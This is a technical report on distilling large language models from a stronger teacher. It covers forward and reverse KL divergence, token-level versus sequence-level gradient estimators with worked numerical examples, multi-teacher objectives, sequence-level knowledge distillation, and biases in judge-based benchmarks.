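# Sequence-level and token-level guidance in distilling large language models from a stronger teacher

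## Teacher and student models, and how a training signal is described

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on signals from another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or better trained, and the aim is usually a student that keeps much of the teacher's ability but costs far less to run. When the models are large language models, the teacher can write an answer for the student to copy, pick the better of two answers, score an answer, or supply a probability for every word that could come next. These signals differ in how much they cost to collect and how much a student can learn from them.

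### Next-token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The prompt plus whatever tokens the model has produced so far make up the prefix. For each prefix the network outputs one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a temperature, normally 1. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the distribution to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

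The model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process. The probability of a complete response is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prefix before it. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.27. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

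### What distillation transfers

Distillation got its name and standard form from work on image and speech recognition. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. For a photograph of a BMW, a classifier might give "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, a difference that the label "BMW" omits. So they trained a small network on the large network's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets, and raised the softmax temperature so that the small probabilities had some weight in the loss.

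On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. Adding the soft targets cut the smaller network's errors to 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the 146-error network had no protection against overfitting. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the researchers corrected a single bias term, which they tuned on the test set.

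Choosing the next token is also a classification task, with the vocabulary as the set of classes, so the same method works at any given prefix. Distilling a language model also requires deciding where the prefixes should come from, a question that did not arise in image recognition.

### Three choices

A teacher can give one training signal for a whole answer or one for each token, so a 200-token answer gets either one signal or 200. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, gives the example of a student that gets an arithmetic problem wrong. A single score for the response trains the student to avoid that response, but it does not show whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic itself.

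Training signals also differ in how much information they carry. The least informative is a binary preference, which marks one of two responses as better. A graded score also indicates by how much. A teacher's complete next-token distribution gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including those the student did not pick. Song and Zheng (2026) stress in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a distribution therefore ranks the alternatives, whereas a judgment covers only the response the student gave. The choice of signal often depends on access to the teacher, because developers can read token probabilities from a white-box teacher but get only text from a black-box one.

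How often a training signal arrives is separate from how much information it carries, though people tend to conflate the two because signals that come at every token are usually rich. Song and Zheng describe a method, TV-OPD, that reduces the teacher's evaluation of each token to a plus or minus sign and a common scale factor, so the signal is frequent but carries very little information. Detailed feedback on a whole essay, by contrast, provides a lot of information in a single signal.

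The remaining choice is whose text the training signal applies to. In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is its rule for choosing its next step, and training is on-policy when it uses text written by the current student. Training on the teacher's text or on a dataset is off-policy. So is training on responses from an earlier version of the student, because the student has changed since. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also uses "on-policy" to describe the histories on which training takes place, and notes that the format of the feedback can vary in both on-policy and off-policy training.

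Off-policy training takes less compute, since a developer can generate the text once and reuse it. Its weakness is exposure bias, which arises because the student trains on text it didn't write but later has to continue its own. Suppose a student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something its teacher would never write. After 100 tokens, about 37% of its responses would still contain no such error, and after 500 tokens, fewer than 1% would. Once it makes such an error, the student is continuing a kind of prefix that did not appear in its training, which makes another error more likely. Lu compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but from positions a novice rarely reaches.

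Song and Zheng trace the problem to a 2011 analysis of imitation learning, which showed that a learner with a small error rate ε on the states the expert visits can, in the worst case, accumulate extra loss proportional to εT² over T steps. Asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches improves this worst case, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. That condition may not hold. In one study of mathematical reasoning that Song and Zheng report, a fixed teacher got fewer answers right as the student-written prefix it had to continue grew longer.

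Three methods that come up constantly in this field fall in different places:

| Method | How often | How much | Whose text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD: supervised training on responses the teacher wrote | Once per prompt, as a complete response | The text alone, without probabilities | The teacher's (off-policy) |
| DPO (direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model) on teacher-labelled pairs | Once per pair of responses | One bit | Usually a fixed set of pairs (off-policy) |
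| On-policy distillation | At every token | From one log-probability to the full distribution | The current student's (on-policy) |

The entry for SeqKD is open to argument. The teacher supplies one finished response, but the training loss treats each token of it as a separate target. For that reason, *Knowledge Distillation*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training toolkit swift, lists supervised training as a dense, per-token method whose "teacher" puts all its probability on a single token. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) likewise treats it as off-policy distillation with sampled tokens. Both descriptions are correct, but this report classes SeqKD as sequence-level because the teacher has to supply a complete response.

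### Forward and reverse KL

When the signal is a distribution, training needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions. With p for the teacher and q for the student:

Forward KL = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v))

Reverse KL = Σ q(v) · ln(q(v)/p(v))

Forward KL averages under the teacher and reverse KL under the student. Let the teacher's probabilities be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as above, and the student's (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Then:

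Forward KL = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(1) = −0.173 + 0.330 + 0 ≈ 0.157

Reverse KL = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(1) = 0.230 − 0.110 + 0 ≈ 0.120

The totals are close, but they come from different tokens. Nearly all of the forward KL comes from the second token, which the student produces too rarely, while the only positive term in the reverse KL comes from the first token, which the student produces too often. If the student never produced the second token, with probabilities (0.9, 0, 0.1), forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL only 0.365.

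Forward KL is called "mode-covering" because it penalises the student for missing anything to which the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it lets the student concentrate on one of the teacher's high-probability options and ignore the rest. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks, and reverse KL puts it on one. This difference depends on the student being too simple to fit the target. ICLR Blogposts' *On LLM Knowledge Distillation* repeats the exercise with a two-peaked student, which fits the target under either direction. How much the direction matters for a real student therefore has to be measured.

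Forward KL is usually used with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's, so comparing the two standard recipes changes both the divergence and the source of the text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, varied them separately, using 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers, a 1-billion-parameter student and tasks in medicine, science and arithmetic. The best average accuracy was 72% when training on the student's text and 73% when training on the teacher's. Accuracy was 71–73% in every configuration with forward KL but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, which was much more sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step).

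In a similar experiment on mathematics with Qwen3 models, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (*Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, 2026) found average gains of 1.8 points from using the student's own text and 2.45 points from reverse KL. The two studies disagree about which KL direction is better, and neither settles the question. They may disagree partly because Piskorz and colleagues used learning rates 20 to 100 times higher, which would be expected to hurt the more sensitive objective. The studies also used different models and tasks.

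### Policy gradients in outline

Some signals, such as a score for a finished answer, give the student no target to copy. Training then relies on a policy gradient. The student samples a response, and a person, a program or another model scores it. The training step raises the probability of the sampled tokens if the score is above some baseline, such as the average score, and lowers it if the score is below, in proportion to the difference. The corresponding quantity for a single token is its advantage, which is how much better that token is than the model's average choice at the same prefix. With only one score per response, the same adjustment applies to every token, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one, and it takes many samples for the errors to average out.

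A white-box teacher can score each token instead. A natural score is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. In the toy example, the first token scores ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29, the second scores ln(0.3/0.1) = +1.10 and the third scores 0. The average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.120, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, at a fixed prefix, reducing the reverse KL is the same as following a policy gradient with this log-ratio as the reward. In practice, the student picks the second token only one time in ten, so it seldom receives the largest correction. Most of the time it learns only that the first token was a little too likely, and not what to write instead.

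### Two meanings of "alignment"

Papers on distillation use "alignment" in two senses. In swift's documentation, a student aligns with its teacher when its next-token probabilities match the teacher's. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, mean alignment with human preferences. A student that copies a rude teacher perfectly is aligned only in the first sense, while a student can please its users even if its probabilities are far from the teacher's. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, recommend checking both how faithfully a student reproduces its teacher and how well it does the task. KL divergence measures faithfulness, and researchers mostly rely on a handful of benchmarks to measure task performance.

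MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics. A strong model judges the answers, either by scoring each one or by picking the better of two. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. A judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the average probability the judge gives to the tested model's answer being better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that this win rate is easy to manipulate. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers, for which the win rate is 50% by construction. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible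 raised it to 64.3%. To calculate a length-controlled win rate, they fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. With this correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

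Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. The judge rates each pair of answers twice on a five-point scale, with the order swapped the second time. The benchmark's main advantage is how well it tells models apart, which matters when comparing two versions of the same student. Among 20 leading models, it separated 87.4% of pairs with confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench and 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval.

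Researchers can evaluate reasoning without judges by using problems whose answers a program can check. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for example, are whole numbers. The two exams given each year total only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. Researchers therefore usually average over several attempts. Many also report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

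Win rates from a model judge need more care than exam marks, partly because the order and length of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Averaging the results from both orders removes most of the order effect. Length bias varies between judges. Of the five in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three favoured expanded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter ones, so a correction fitted to one judge may not suit another.

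The most worrying bias for distillation research is a judge's preference for its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found early on that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than humans did, but they had too little data to call this a bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) has since found the preference in newer judges that handle images as well as text. If the judge is also the teacher, or a close relative of it, a student can raise its win rate by sounding like its teacher. The win rate then partly measures alignment in the first sense, while the paper reports it as alignment in the second. Researchers can check for this with a judge from a different model family or a sample of human votes.

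## How the whole-response objective and the token-by-token objective are related

The KL formulas in the previous section compared two next-token distributions at one prefix. They also apply to complete responses, with the sum running over every possible response instead of every token. No computer can evaluate that sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different responses of 20 tokens. The chain rule for KL replaces the sum with next-token divergences along sampled text. It also explains why two training methods can have the same loss and still change the student differently.

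### The chain rule

Write q(y) for the probability the student gives to a whole response y, and p(y) for the teacher's. Both are products of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token:

ln(q(y)/p(y)) = Σₜ ln(q(yₜ | prefix)/p(yₜ | prefix))

Reverse KL is the average of the left side over responses the student writes, so it is also the average of the right side. The term for position t depends only on the prefix and on the token yₜ, and whatever comes later averages out. At a given prefix, averaging the term over the student's possible next tokens gives the reverse KL at that prefix. Therefore:

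Reverse KL over responses = Σₜ average of (reverse KL at the prefix), with prefixes from the student

Forward KL works the same way with the two models swapped:

Forward KL over responses = Σₜ average of (forward KL at the prefix), with prefixes from the teacher

Zhao and colleagues derive both identities for fixed-length responses. The same derivations cover responses of varying length, as long as the end-of-response marker counts as a token.

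Suppose, for example, that the vocabulary is just A and B, and every response has two tokens. The student gives each token a probability of 0.5 at every prefix. The teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 at the first position. At the second position, it gives A a probability of 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B. The reverse KL is 0.511 at the first position, 0.511 after A and 0 after B. The student writes A first half the time, so the token-by-token total is 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.511 = 0.766. Computing the reverse KL directly over the four whole responses AA, AB, BA and BB gives the same number.

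### Any divergence on any text

In both identities, the prefixes come from the model whose responses are averaged over. Reverse KL over whole responses therefore uses prefixes from the student, and forward KL uses prefixes from the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, point out that this constraint disappears if the objective is defined from the start as a sum over tokens. A developer can then choose the source of text and the divergence independently.

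The two-token example has four such combinations:

| | Prefixes from the student | Prefixes from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL at each prefix | 0.766 (equals reverse KL over responses) | 0.971 |
| Forward KL at each prefix | 0.552 | 0.699 (equals forward KL over responses) |

The combinations without a whole-response equivalent are still usable losses, and they are zero when the student matches the teacher. The experiments by Piskorz and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues varied the divergence and the text separately, which required such combinations.

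*f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed f-DISTILL, a general form of distillation that minimizes an f-divergence. An f-divergence has the form Σ q(y) · f(p(y)/q(y)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u ln u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −ln u gives reverse KL. Other choices give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

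Wen and colleagues reduced divergences over whole responses to per-token losses. The reduction is exact for both KLs and for Jensen–Shannon, but for total variation the per-token loss is only an upper bound. Forward KL uses the teacher's text, reverse KL uses the student's, and the two symmetric divergences, Jensen–Shannon and total variation, use both. For the Jensen–Shannon reduction to be exact, the two models' probabilities have to be averaged over whole responses. At a given prefix, that average gives more weight to whichever model was more likely to write the prefix, so a plain 50–50 average of the next-token probabilities gives a different loss.

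Wen and colleagues trained small students to summarise, translate, hold a dialogue and describe structured data. In describing structured data, the students' scores for overlap with reference texts were 46.24 with forward KL, 45.63 with reverse KL, 46.85 with Jensen–Shannon and 46.95 with total variation, against 48.56 for the teacher. The two symmetric divergences, Jensen–Shannon and total variation, also did best on most measures for the other tasks. But each divergence was paired with its own source of training text, so the gain could come from the symmetry or from training on both models' text.

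### Why equal values give different updates

Changing the student's parameters changes both its next-token probabilities at each prefix and which prefixes it generates. Both effects change the reverse KL over responses. Token-level training normally leaves out the second effect because it treats the prefixes of the student's sampled responses as fixed data.

When the teacher writes the training text, updating the student does not change that text. Forward KL over whole responses and forward KL per token therefore have the same value and train the student in the same way. Training with the two objectives differs only on-policy, when the student writes the text.

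To see how, let cₜ be the student-to-teacher log-ratio of the token at position t. This is the per-token reward from the previous section with its sign reversed, so it acts as a cost: it is positive when the student likes the token more than the teacher does. Let sₜ be the gradient of the log-probability of that token, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the token more likely. The two gradient estimates from a sampled response are:

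Token-level: Σₜ cₜ · sₜ

Sequence-level: Σₜ (cₜ + cₜ₊₁ + … to the end of the response) · sₜ

The sequence-level gradient estimate weights each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones. Earlier log-ratios can be left out because the current token cannot affect them, so their contribution averages to zero. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a token with a positive weight becomes less likely.

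Suppose the student in the example writes AA. The log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 for the first token and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609 for the second. The token-level update weights the first A by −0.588 alone and raises its probability. The sequence-level update weights the first A by −0.588 + 1.609 = 1.02 and lowers its probability, because this A led to a token that has low probability under the teacher. Both updates lower the probability of the second A.

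A single sample can be misleading, however. If the student writes AB instead, both log-ratios are −0.588, and the sequence-level update raises the probability of the first A with a weight of −1.18. On average over all four responses, both methods make the first A more likely, but the sequence-level update is about three-quarters as strong as the token-level one.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) describes exactly how the two objectives still differ after averaging. At any prefix, the sequence-level update equals a token-level reverse-KL update towards an altered teacher. The altered teacher's probability for each token is the real teacher's probability multiplied by exp(−D), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where D is the reverse KL over everything that would follow that token. In the example, D is 0.511 after A and 0 after B.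 This reduces the teacher's 0.9 for A to 0.54 and leaves its 0.1 for B unchanged, so after rescaling, the student's target for A is 84% instead of 90%. Strauss and colleagues call this preference for tokens after which the two models already agree "future agreement bias". In this example, the bias shrinks as the student learns what to write after A.

Existing methods differ in whether they include the later log-ratios. MiniLLM, an early method for distilling language models with reverse KL, includes them, so its update at each position depends on everything downstream, as *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows. The recipe that Lu popularised omits them. It also makes a separate approximation by using only the token the student picked instead of the full distribution. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) shows that using only the sampled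 token only adds noise, while dropping the later log-ratios changes the average update.

### Trading bias for variance

The token-level estimator is a biased estimator of the sequence-level gradient, meaning that its average differs from that gradient, because it omits the products of each token's sₜ with the log-ratios of later tokens. However, it tends to be less noisy. In the two-token example, the update to the first A's logit has a standard deviation across samples of 0.26 with the token-level estimator and 0.55 with the sequence-level one.

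*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) studied this trade-off for longer responses. It connected the two estimators with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the next token's log-ratio by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The result is the token-level estimator at γ = 0 and the sequence-level estimator at γ = 1. For the response AA, the weight on the first token is −0.588 + 1.609γ, so the update changes direction at γ ≈ 0.37.

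Fu and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the variance of the two estimates. Suppose that every log-ratio has an absolute value of at most B and every gradient sₜ has a norm of at most C. For a response of T tokens, the token-level estimate then has a norm of at most T·B·C, so its variance is at most T²B²C². The sequence-level estimate multiplies a sum of T log-ratios by a sum of T gradients, so its norm can reach T²·B·C and its variance is at most T⁴B²C². Making responses ten times longer therefore raises the token-level variance bound by a factor of 100 and the sequence-level bound by a factor of 10,000.

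These are upper bounds for the worst case, where every term is as large as possible and points in the same direction, and that is unlikely in real training. If the token-level terms were uncorrelated, the variance of their sum would grow in proportion to T rather than T². The constant B is also an idealisation, because the log-ratio becomes very large when the teacher gives a token a probability very close to zero. The bounds show why long responses could be a problem for sequence-level training, but a developer cannot use them to predict how much noisier a particular run will be.

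Fu and colleagues tested the effect in a toy experiment in which a network of about 4,000 parameters moved a point along a line. One task was to move the point from +2 to −3, and the other was its mirror image. They trained a teacher for each task, then distilled both teachers into one student, alternating between the tasks. They tried five values of γ with three random seeds each, and estimated the gradient variance by splitting each batch of 64 trajectories into eight parts and comparing the parts' gradients.

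The variance spiked early in training at every setting. Later, it usually stayed higher for larger γ, and in several runs it was between ten and several thousand times as high at a γ of 0.75 or 1 as at smaller values. The student consistently moved towards the target in both tasks when γ was 0, but often drifted away and settled elsewhere when γ was 1.

The direction of the effect is reasonably clear, but we can infer little about language models from its size. Fu and colleagues treat their variance measure as only a qualitative proxy. The experiment also does not establish that noise made the student drift. Strauss and colleagues prove, for a simple navigation task, that future agreement bias can misdirect a student even when the gradient is exact. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on long responses should stay at the token level, although the sampled-token version has its own failure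 modes.

Subtracting a baseline is another way to reduce variance, besides discounting. *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the negative of the reverse KL at the current prefix, which the training software can calculate from probabilities it already has. In the example, the average log-ratio at the first position is 0.511. Subtracting it changes the weights from −0.588 for A and 1.609 for B to −1.10 and +1.10. With only two tokens, lowering B's probability raises A's by the same amount, so every sample now gives the same update and the variance at this position is zero. With a real vocabulary, some variance would remain.

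A baseline that depends only on the prefix does not change the average update, but changing γ does. Oh and colleagues therefore call their estimator unbiased, by which they mean unbiased relative to the token-level gradient. It still omits the later log-ratios, so its bias relative to the sequence-level gradient is the same with or without the baseline.

### When the two objectives lead to the same student

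With a single teacher and a student flexible enough to copy it, the two objectives have the same optimum. Each reaches zero only when the student's next-token probabilities match the teacher's at every prefix the student can produce. Zucchet and Linderman show that near this optimum, forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient on the same prefixes, provided the student's and teacher's probabilities are close in relative terms for every token, including rare ones.

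Token-level training can reach this optimum even though its updates do not follow the gradient of the reported loss. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) proved, in the setting of reinforcement learning, that token-level updates on the student's own trajectories are generally not the gradient of any function, so training does not steadily reduce any single quantity. It also proved that a student whose probabilities can be adjusted separately for every state still converges to the teacher.

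That guarantee can fail once the student also receives rewards from its environment. Czarnecki and colleagues constructed a case in which the student cannot distinguish two states that the teacher can, and the student's policy oscillates forever. Adding the next step's distillation loss as a penalty restored the influence of later steps, which made the updates a true gradient again and stopped the oscillation.

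In practice, students usually cannot match their teachers everywhere, so different students may minimise the two objectives. Even at a prefix where the next-token probabilities already match, the sequence-level gradient is zero only if the remaining mismatch is the same after every possible token. If a student cannot imitate one of its teacher's ways of solving a problem, it can lower its reverse KL over whole responses by using that approach less often, but a token-level update does not account for this benefit.

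The objectives also differ when there are several teachers, even if the student can represent any distribution. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out which student minimises the average divergence from all the teachers. With forward KL over responses, its response probabilities are a weighted arithmetic average of the teachers', while with reverse KL they are a weighted geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1.

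The geometric average that reverse KL produces behaves quite differently when the teachers disagree. One example has ten possible responses and two teachers, an expert with a weight of 0.9 and an uninformed teacher that assigns all ten the same probability. Reverse KL gives the correct response a higher probability than forward KL does if the expert assigns it more than about 76%. But if the second teacher is misleading instead of uninformed, it can push the correct response's probability towards zero under reverse KL, despite its weight of only 0.1. Under forward KL, if the expert assigns the correct response 99%, its final probability is at least 89%.

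The second teacher has to be extremely confident to do this. If the expert gives the correct response a probability of 99%, the second teacher would have to give it about 10^−18 to bring the combined probability down to one half. Such confidence is more plausible for whole responses than it sounds, because small differences between token probabilities multiply. A teacher that gives each token of the correct response 0.8 times the probability of the corresponding token of a wrong one reaches this level in about 175 tokens.

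When the geometric average is generated one token at a time, the target probability of a token at each prefix is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is the geometric average of the teachers' probabilities for that token, and the second is the sum of the corresponding products of the teachers' probabilities over every possible continuation after it. The second factor is larger when the continuations are spread out than when they concentrate on a few responses, so it favours tokens that many different continuations could follow.

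Di and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b. One teacher, an expert with a weight of 0.9, assigns probability 0.99 to the correct first token, a. After an initial a, it chooses a 99% of the time at each later position, and after an initial b, it picks at random. The other teacher always picks at random. Once the random teacher's constant contribution is cancelled, each further position multiplies the continuation factor for b by 1.072 but the factor for a by only 1.007.

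For one-token responses, the reverse-KL target gives the correct first token a probability of 98%. This falls to 85% for 40-token responses, and from 68 tokens onwards the wrong first token is more likely, even though both teachers' first-token probabilities stay the same. The forward-KL target gives the correct first token 94% at every length. A token-level reverse-KL objective, which has no continuation factor, keeps it at 98%.

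This also matters for developers who use a single teacher, because many of them penalise the student for moving too far from its starting point, and Di and colleagues treat that starting model as an additional teacher. They suggest the reversal may be one reason on-policy distillation becomes unstable on long responses. However, the reversal arises only when each token's update includes the log-ratios of later tokens, and most current systems use the token-level update instead.

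## Training the student on complete teacher responses

SeqKD, the simplest way to distil a language model, trains the student on responses the teacher wrote. It crudely approximates matching the teacher's distribution over whole responses, but it has worked well since its first tests.

### From every possible response to one

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed the method for machine translation. They started from the usual training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the human translation, and replaced that single translation with the teacher's distribution over all possible translations:

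Loss = −Σ p(y) · ln q(y)

Here p is the teacher, q is the student, and the sum runs over every possible translation y of a source sentence. This loss equals the forward KL over whole responses plus a term that does not depend on the student, so the same student minimises both. The sum is intractable, so Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's whole distribution with its single most probable translation. Finding that translation exactly is also intractable, so they used beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only the most probable partial translations at each step (five in their experiments). If ŷ is the most probable translation the search finds, the loss becomes −ln q(ŷ).

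A developer trains a teacher, uses it with beam search to translate every source sentence in the training set, and trains the student on these translations instead of the human ones. The last step is ordinary next-token training.

Kim and Rush found that training on the teacher's single best translation worked well, though one translation seems to represent little of the teacher's distribution. The teacher's translation from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in the German experiments and 2.3% in the Thai ones. The top five from beam search had only 2.8% and 3.8%. Kim and Rush pointed out that sampling translations from the teacher would be another way to estimate the sum.

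They compared SeqKD with word-level distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's distribution at each word of the human translation. A third method combined the two by having the student match the teacher's distribution at each word of the teacher's own translation. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The first number in each cell is for greedy decoding and the second is for beam search.

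| Student | No distillation | Word-level | SeqKD | Combined | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 84M parameters | 14.7 / 17.6 | 15.4 / 17.7 | 18.9 / 19.0 | 18.7 / 18.9 | 17.7 / 19.5 |
| English to German, 49M parameters | 14.1 / 16.9 | 14.9 / 17.6 | 18.1 / 18.1 | 17.9 / 18.8 | 17.7 / 19.5 |
| Thai to English, 8M parameters | 10.6 / 12.7 | 11.8 / 13.6 | 12.8 / 13.4 | 13.7 / 14.2 | 14.3 / 15.7 |

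SeqKD clearly beat word-level distillation in German, but the two were close in Thai under beam search. The gains were largest with greedy decoding, so beam search was nearly unnecessary for the SeqKD students. The 84M student with greedy decoding translated about ten times as many words per second as the teacher with beam search.

The word-level student learned from the teacher's distributions on human translations, while the SeqKD student trained on the teacher's translations without its distributions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. The combined method, which uses both the teacher's translations and its distributions, helps to separate the two effects. For the 84M student, switching word-level distillation from human translations to the teacher's raised the greedy score from 15.4 to 18.7, and adding the teacher's distributions to SeqKD made almost no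 difference. Most of the benefit in German therefore seems to have come from the text, but in Thai the distributions added a further 0.8 to 0.9 points.

Kim and Rush suggest that SeqKD lets a small student use its parameters to model the translations its teacher is likely to produce, rather than all the others. Their measurements fit this explanation. The 84M student gave its own greedy translation an average probability of 16.9% after SeqKD, compared with 0.9% without distillation. Its perplexity on human translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, meaning that it predicted them less well, even though its own translations had improved.

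A variant called sequence-level interpolation also uses the human translations. It fine-tunes the student on whichever of the teacher's 35 best beam-search candidates is closest to the human version. This raised the 84M student's beam-search score from 19.0 to 19.3, only 0.2 below the teacher's.

### Sampling instead of beam search

Developers now routinely fine-tune students on answers that a stronger model has written. The practice spread after DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, show that the training loss is the same as Kim and Rush's, except that ŷ is a random sample from the teacher instead of the output of beam search. Developers can also draw several samples for each prompt, as *In Good GRACEs* (2025) does.

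Sampling the teacher's responses instead of using beam search changes what the student learns. Suppose a teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the response is only one token long, beam search always returns the first, so a student that learned perfectly would never produce the other two. With sampling, the second token is the target 30% of the time and the third 10% of the time, so a perfect student would learn the teacher's probabilities. On average, the loss with sampling equals the sum that Kim and Rush could not compute.

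This holds only if the developer samples at a temperature of 1 and keeps every response. At a temperature of 0.6, the student's target in this example would be about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. Developers commonly discard wrong answers, which also moves the target away from the teacher's distribution, though usually in a direction they want.

Yan and colleagues measured how the teacher's sampling temperature affected a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. After training on 50,000 mathematical answers sampled at 0.6 from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the student scored 81.7% on the 2024 AIME and 71.9% on the 2025 exam. With answers sampled at 1.0 instead, it scored 83.1% and 76.1%, even though its training loss stayed higher. Training on 50,000 answers sampled at 0.6 and then 50,000 sampled at 1.0 gave 85.2% and 81.3%, compared with 83.1% and 78.9% for 100,000 answers all sampled at 1.0.

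The advantage of the higher temperature was less consistent with a second teacher, Qwen3-Next-80B. With 25,000 answers, the higher temperature raised the AIME 2024 score by 3.9 points but lowered the AIME 2025 score by 1.1. Differences of a point or two on the AIME mean little, but the larger gains suggest that more varied teacher text can help the student even when it is harder to learn.

### A loss for every token, but only one text

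The SeqKD loss has a separate term for each token, but the student learns only which token the teacher wrote at each position. It does not learn whether the teacher gave that token a probability of 0.99 or 0.3, or what the alternatives were.

As a result, individual updates can move a token's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose the student gives the first token in the example a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gives it 0.6. The student's probability should fall, but SeqKD raises it whenever the teacher's text contains that token. Yan and colleagues call these "misleading gradients" and treat them as a basic weakness of the method.

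When the teacher's responses are unfiltered and sampled at a temperature of 1, individual updates are noisy but unbiased. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.8, the teacher writes that token 60% of the time, and each time the update to the token's logit is +0.2 (1 minus the student's 0.8). The other 40% of the time, the update is −0.8. The average is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2, which is the teacher's probability minus the student's. However, a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the student usually gets one sample per prefix, and the noise has to average out across similar prefixes.

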